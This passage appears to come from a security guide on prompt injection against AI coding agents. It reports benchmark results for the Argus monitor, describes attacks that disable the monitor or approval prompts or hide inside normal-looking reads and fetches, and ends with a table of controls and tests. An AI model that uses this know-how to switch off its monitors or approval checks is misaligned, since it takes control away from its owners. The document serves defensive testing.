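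Argus also tracks data from credential files. If a program has read such a file, Argus doesn't automatically let it send data, even to a generally approved site. When Argus refuses an action, it stops only the command responsible, so the agent can try another approach. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session.

The researchers ran each attack five times on each model and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. They also ran 43 harmless tasks to count false alarms.

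| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly overstated because its attack success rate with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to switch Argus off, while its rate without Argus doesn't. On the 111 attacks counted in both cases, the rate fell from 97.3% to 44.1%, which is still a large improvement.

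Argus did best against attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole credentials. It did much worse when the harmful action resembled normal work, such as reading a file, searching the web or fetching a page. With every model except Opus 4.7, more than half of the attacks in each of these groups succeeded despite Argus.

Six attacks targeted Argus's own rules for allowing connections. Three of the six succeeded against both GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, with or without Argus. With Argus, the number of successful attacks rose from two to three against Sonnet 4.6 and fell from three to none against Opus 4.7. Six attacks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but determined attackers would use this kind of attack, and Argus gave three of the four models no measurable protection against it.

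Argus reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, because the agent could usually continue after a refusal. It took about 21 milliseconds to attach, and the researchers describe the overhead as negligible. But they didn't measure how much Argus slows an agent's file and network operations afterwards, or how long the second model's judgements take and how much they cost.

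Argus runs only on Linux and can't follow an attack from one independent agent to another. It also allows harm that stays within the task, such as writing false information in a file the user asked the agent to edit. In the Copilot attack, it would let the agent edit the settings file because the file is in the project folder. But Argus doesn't depend on those settings, so it would still check what the attacker's command did afterwards.

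In the same test, instructions and filters did little to protect a susceptible model. GPT-5.1 without a defence resisted 2.7% of the attacks. Marking outside text as untrusted made no difference, and telling the model to ignore instructions in that text raised the figure only to 3.6%. DataSentinel, a separate model that screens content before the agent reads it, stopped 22.2% but raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs. Unit 42 recommends strengthening the agent's instructions against eight of its nine attacks. That may help with a more resistant model, but an owner shouldn't rely on it.

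### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can be a strong defence if the user reads it, understands it and can refuse. Continue's filter did far better in Adversa AI's test with prompts turned on than in automatic mode, but that result assumes the user would have refused every command that triggered a prompt.

That assumption is generous. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day will see about 11,500 in 230 working days. If only one of them comes from an attack, the rest are for harmless actions. Reading each prompt carefully almost never catches an attack, so people get used to accepting prompts or switch to an automatic mode, as Adversa AI acknowledges.

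Even careful users may not see what they are approving, as with the hidden text in IBM's test and the disguised branch name in Codex. In Adversa AI's attack on Plandex, reading the prompt carefully would not have revealed the harmful step, because it was in a file.

Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare and describe a result the user can judge. "Publish version 2.3.0 to everyone?" is easier to answer than a question about a long shell command, and npm's staged publishing uses a similar prompt. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because routine commands can run inside it without approval. The prompts also have to be outside the agent's control, because in the attacks on OpenClaw and Copilot, the attacker turned them off.

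### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because a model doesn't inherently separate instructions from data. OpenAI admitted the same possibility in December 2025, according to The Decoder. A few months earlier, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

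The newest test results give practical reasons to be less pessimistic, but they don't weaken David C's argument. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which shows that a model can learn to resist the attacks in a test. The model still has no separate channel for instructions, so nobody can rule out an attack outside the test, and Phantom shows that a program can search for one automatically.

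CaMeL avoids this problem by not requiring the model to recognise an attack. Microsoft's FIDES takes a similar approach, and PYMNTS describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. A designer can prove that an email's contents will never determine who receives a message, even if the email completely fools the model that reads it. This is compatible with David C's view because the proof concerns what the agent can do and doesn't depend on whether the model is fooled.

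Such a proof covers only the policy someone wrote, which may allow too much. It also assumes that the interpreter and tools work as designed, but a single coding mistake can make that untrue, as when Gemini CLI failed to enforce its list of permitted commands. And the proof can't stop planted text from making a summary false.

For tasks with predictable steps, such as sorting issues or processing invoices, provable limits are worth the loss of flexibility. Open-ended work such as programming fits a fixed plan less well, so a model that resists manipulation, run inside a sandbox with few secrets, is more practical. OpenAI's guidance from March 2026, as summarised by the security company Penligent, also advises designing agents so that successful manipulation does limited harm.

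### Testing each control

To test the limits around an agent, an owner can temporarily replace the model with a simple script that requests forbidden actions, such as reading a dummy secret or contacting an unapproved address. If the harness and sandbox block every request, they can stop these actions without relying on the model to refuse them. The owner should then run the agent's normal tasks to check that it can still do its job.

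Testers can run all the tests in this table on a separate copy of the system, using harmless stand-ins for real attacks, such as a command that prints the date.

| Weakness | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Require a login, and let public endpoints run only what the owner stored | Send every type of request without a login, and confirm that public endpoints ignore any code supplied |
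| Unchecked connection origin | Accept connections only from the control page's own address | Open a page from another site and confirm that it can't connect, even with a valid token |
| Command injection | Run the program without a shell, and separate options from data | Put shell punctuation in every name a user can choose, and confirm that it stays plain text |
| SQL injection | Use bound parameters, and accept column and label names only from a fixed list | Enter "O'Brien" in every field, including the names of labels |
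| Unsafe deserialization | Load only permitted types | Load a file that names a harmless type not on the list, and confirm that the program refuses it instead of just logging a warning |
| Agent can change its own settings | Store the settings where the agent's account can't write | Try to turn off the approval prompts using each of the agent's tools |
| Indirect prompt injection | Separate untrusted text from sensitive tools, and limit files, network access and tokens | Replace the model with the script described above, then attack the real model repeatedly with an adaptive tool |
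| Stolen token | Limit what each token opens and how long it lasts | Try the token on a system it shouldn't open, and again after it has expired or the owner has revoked it |
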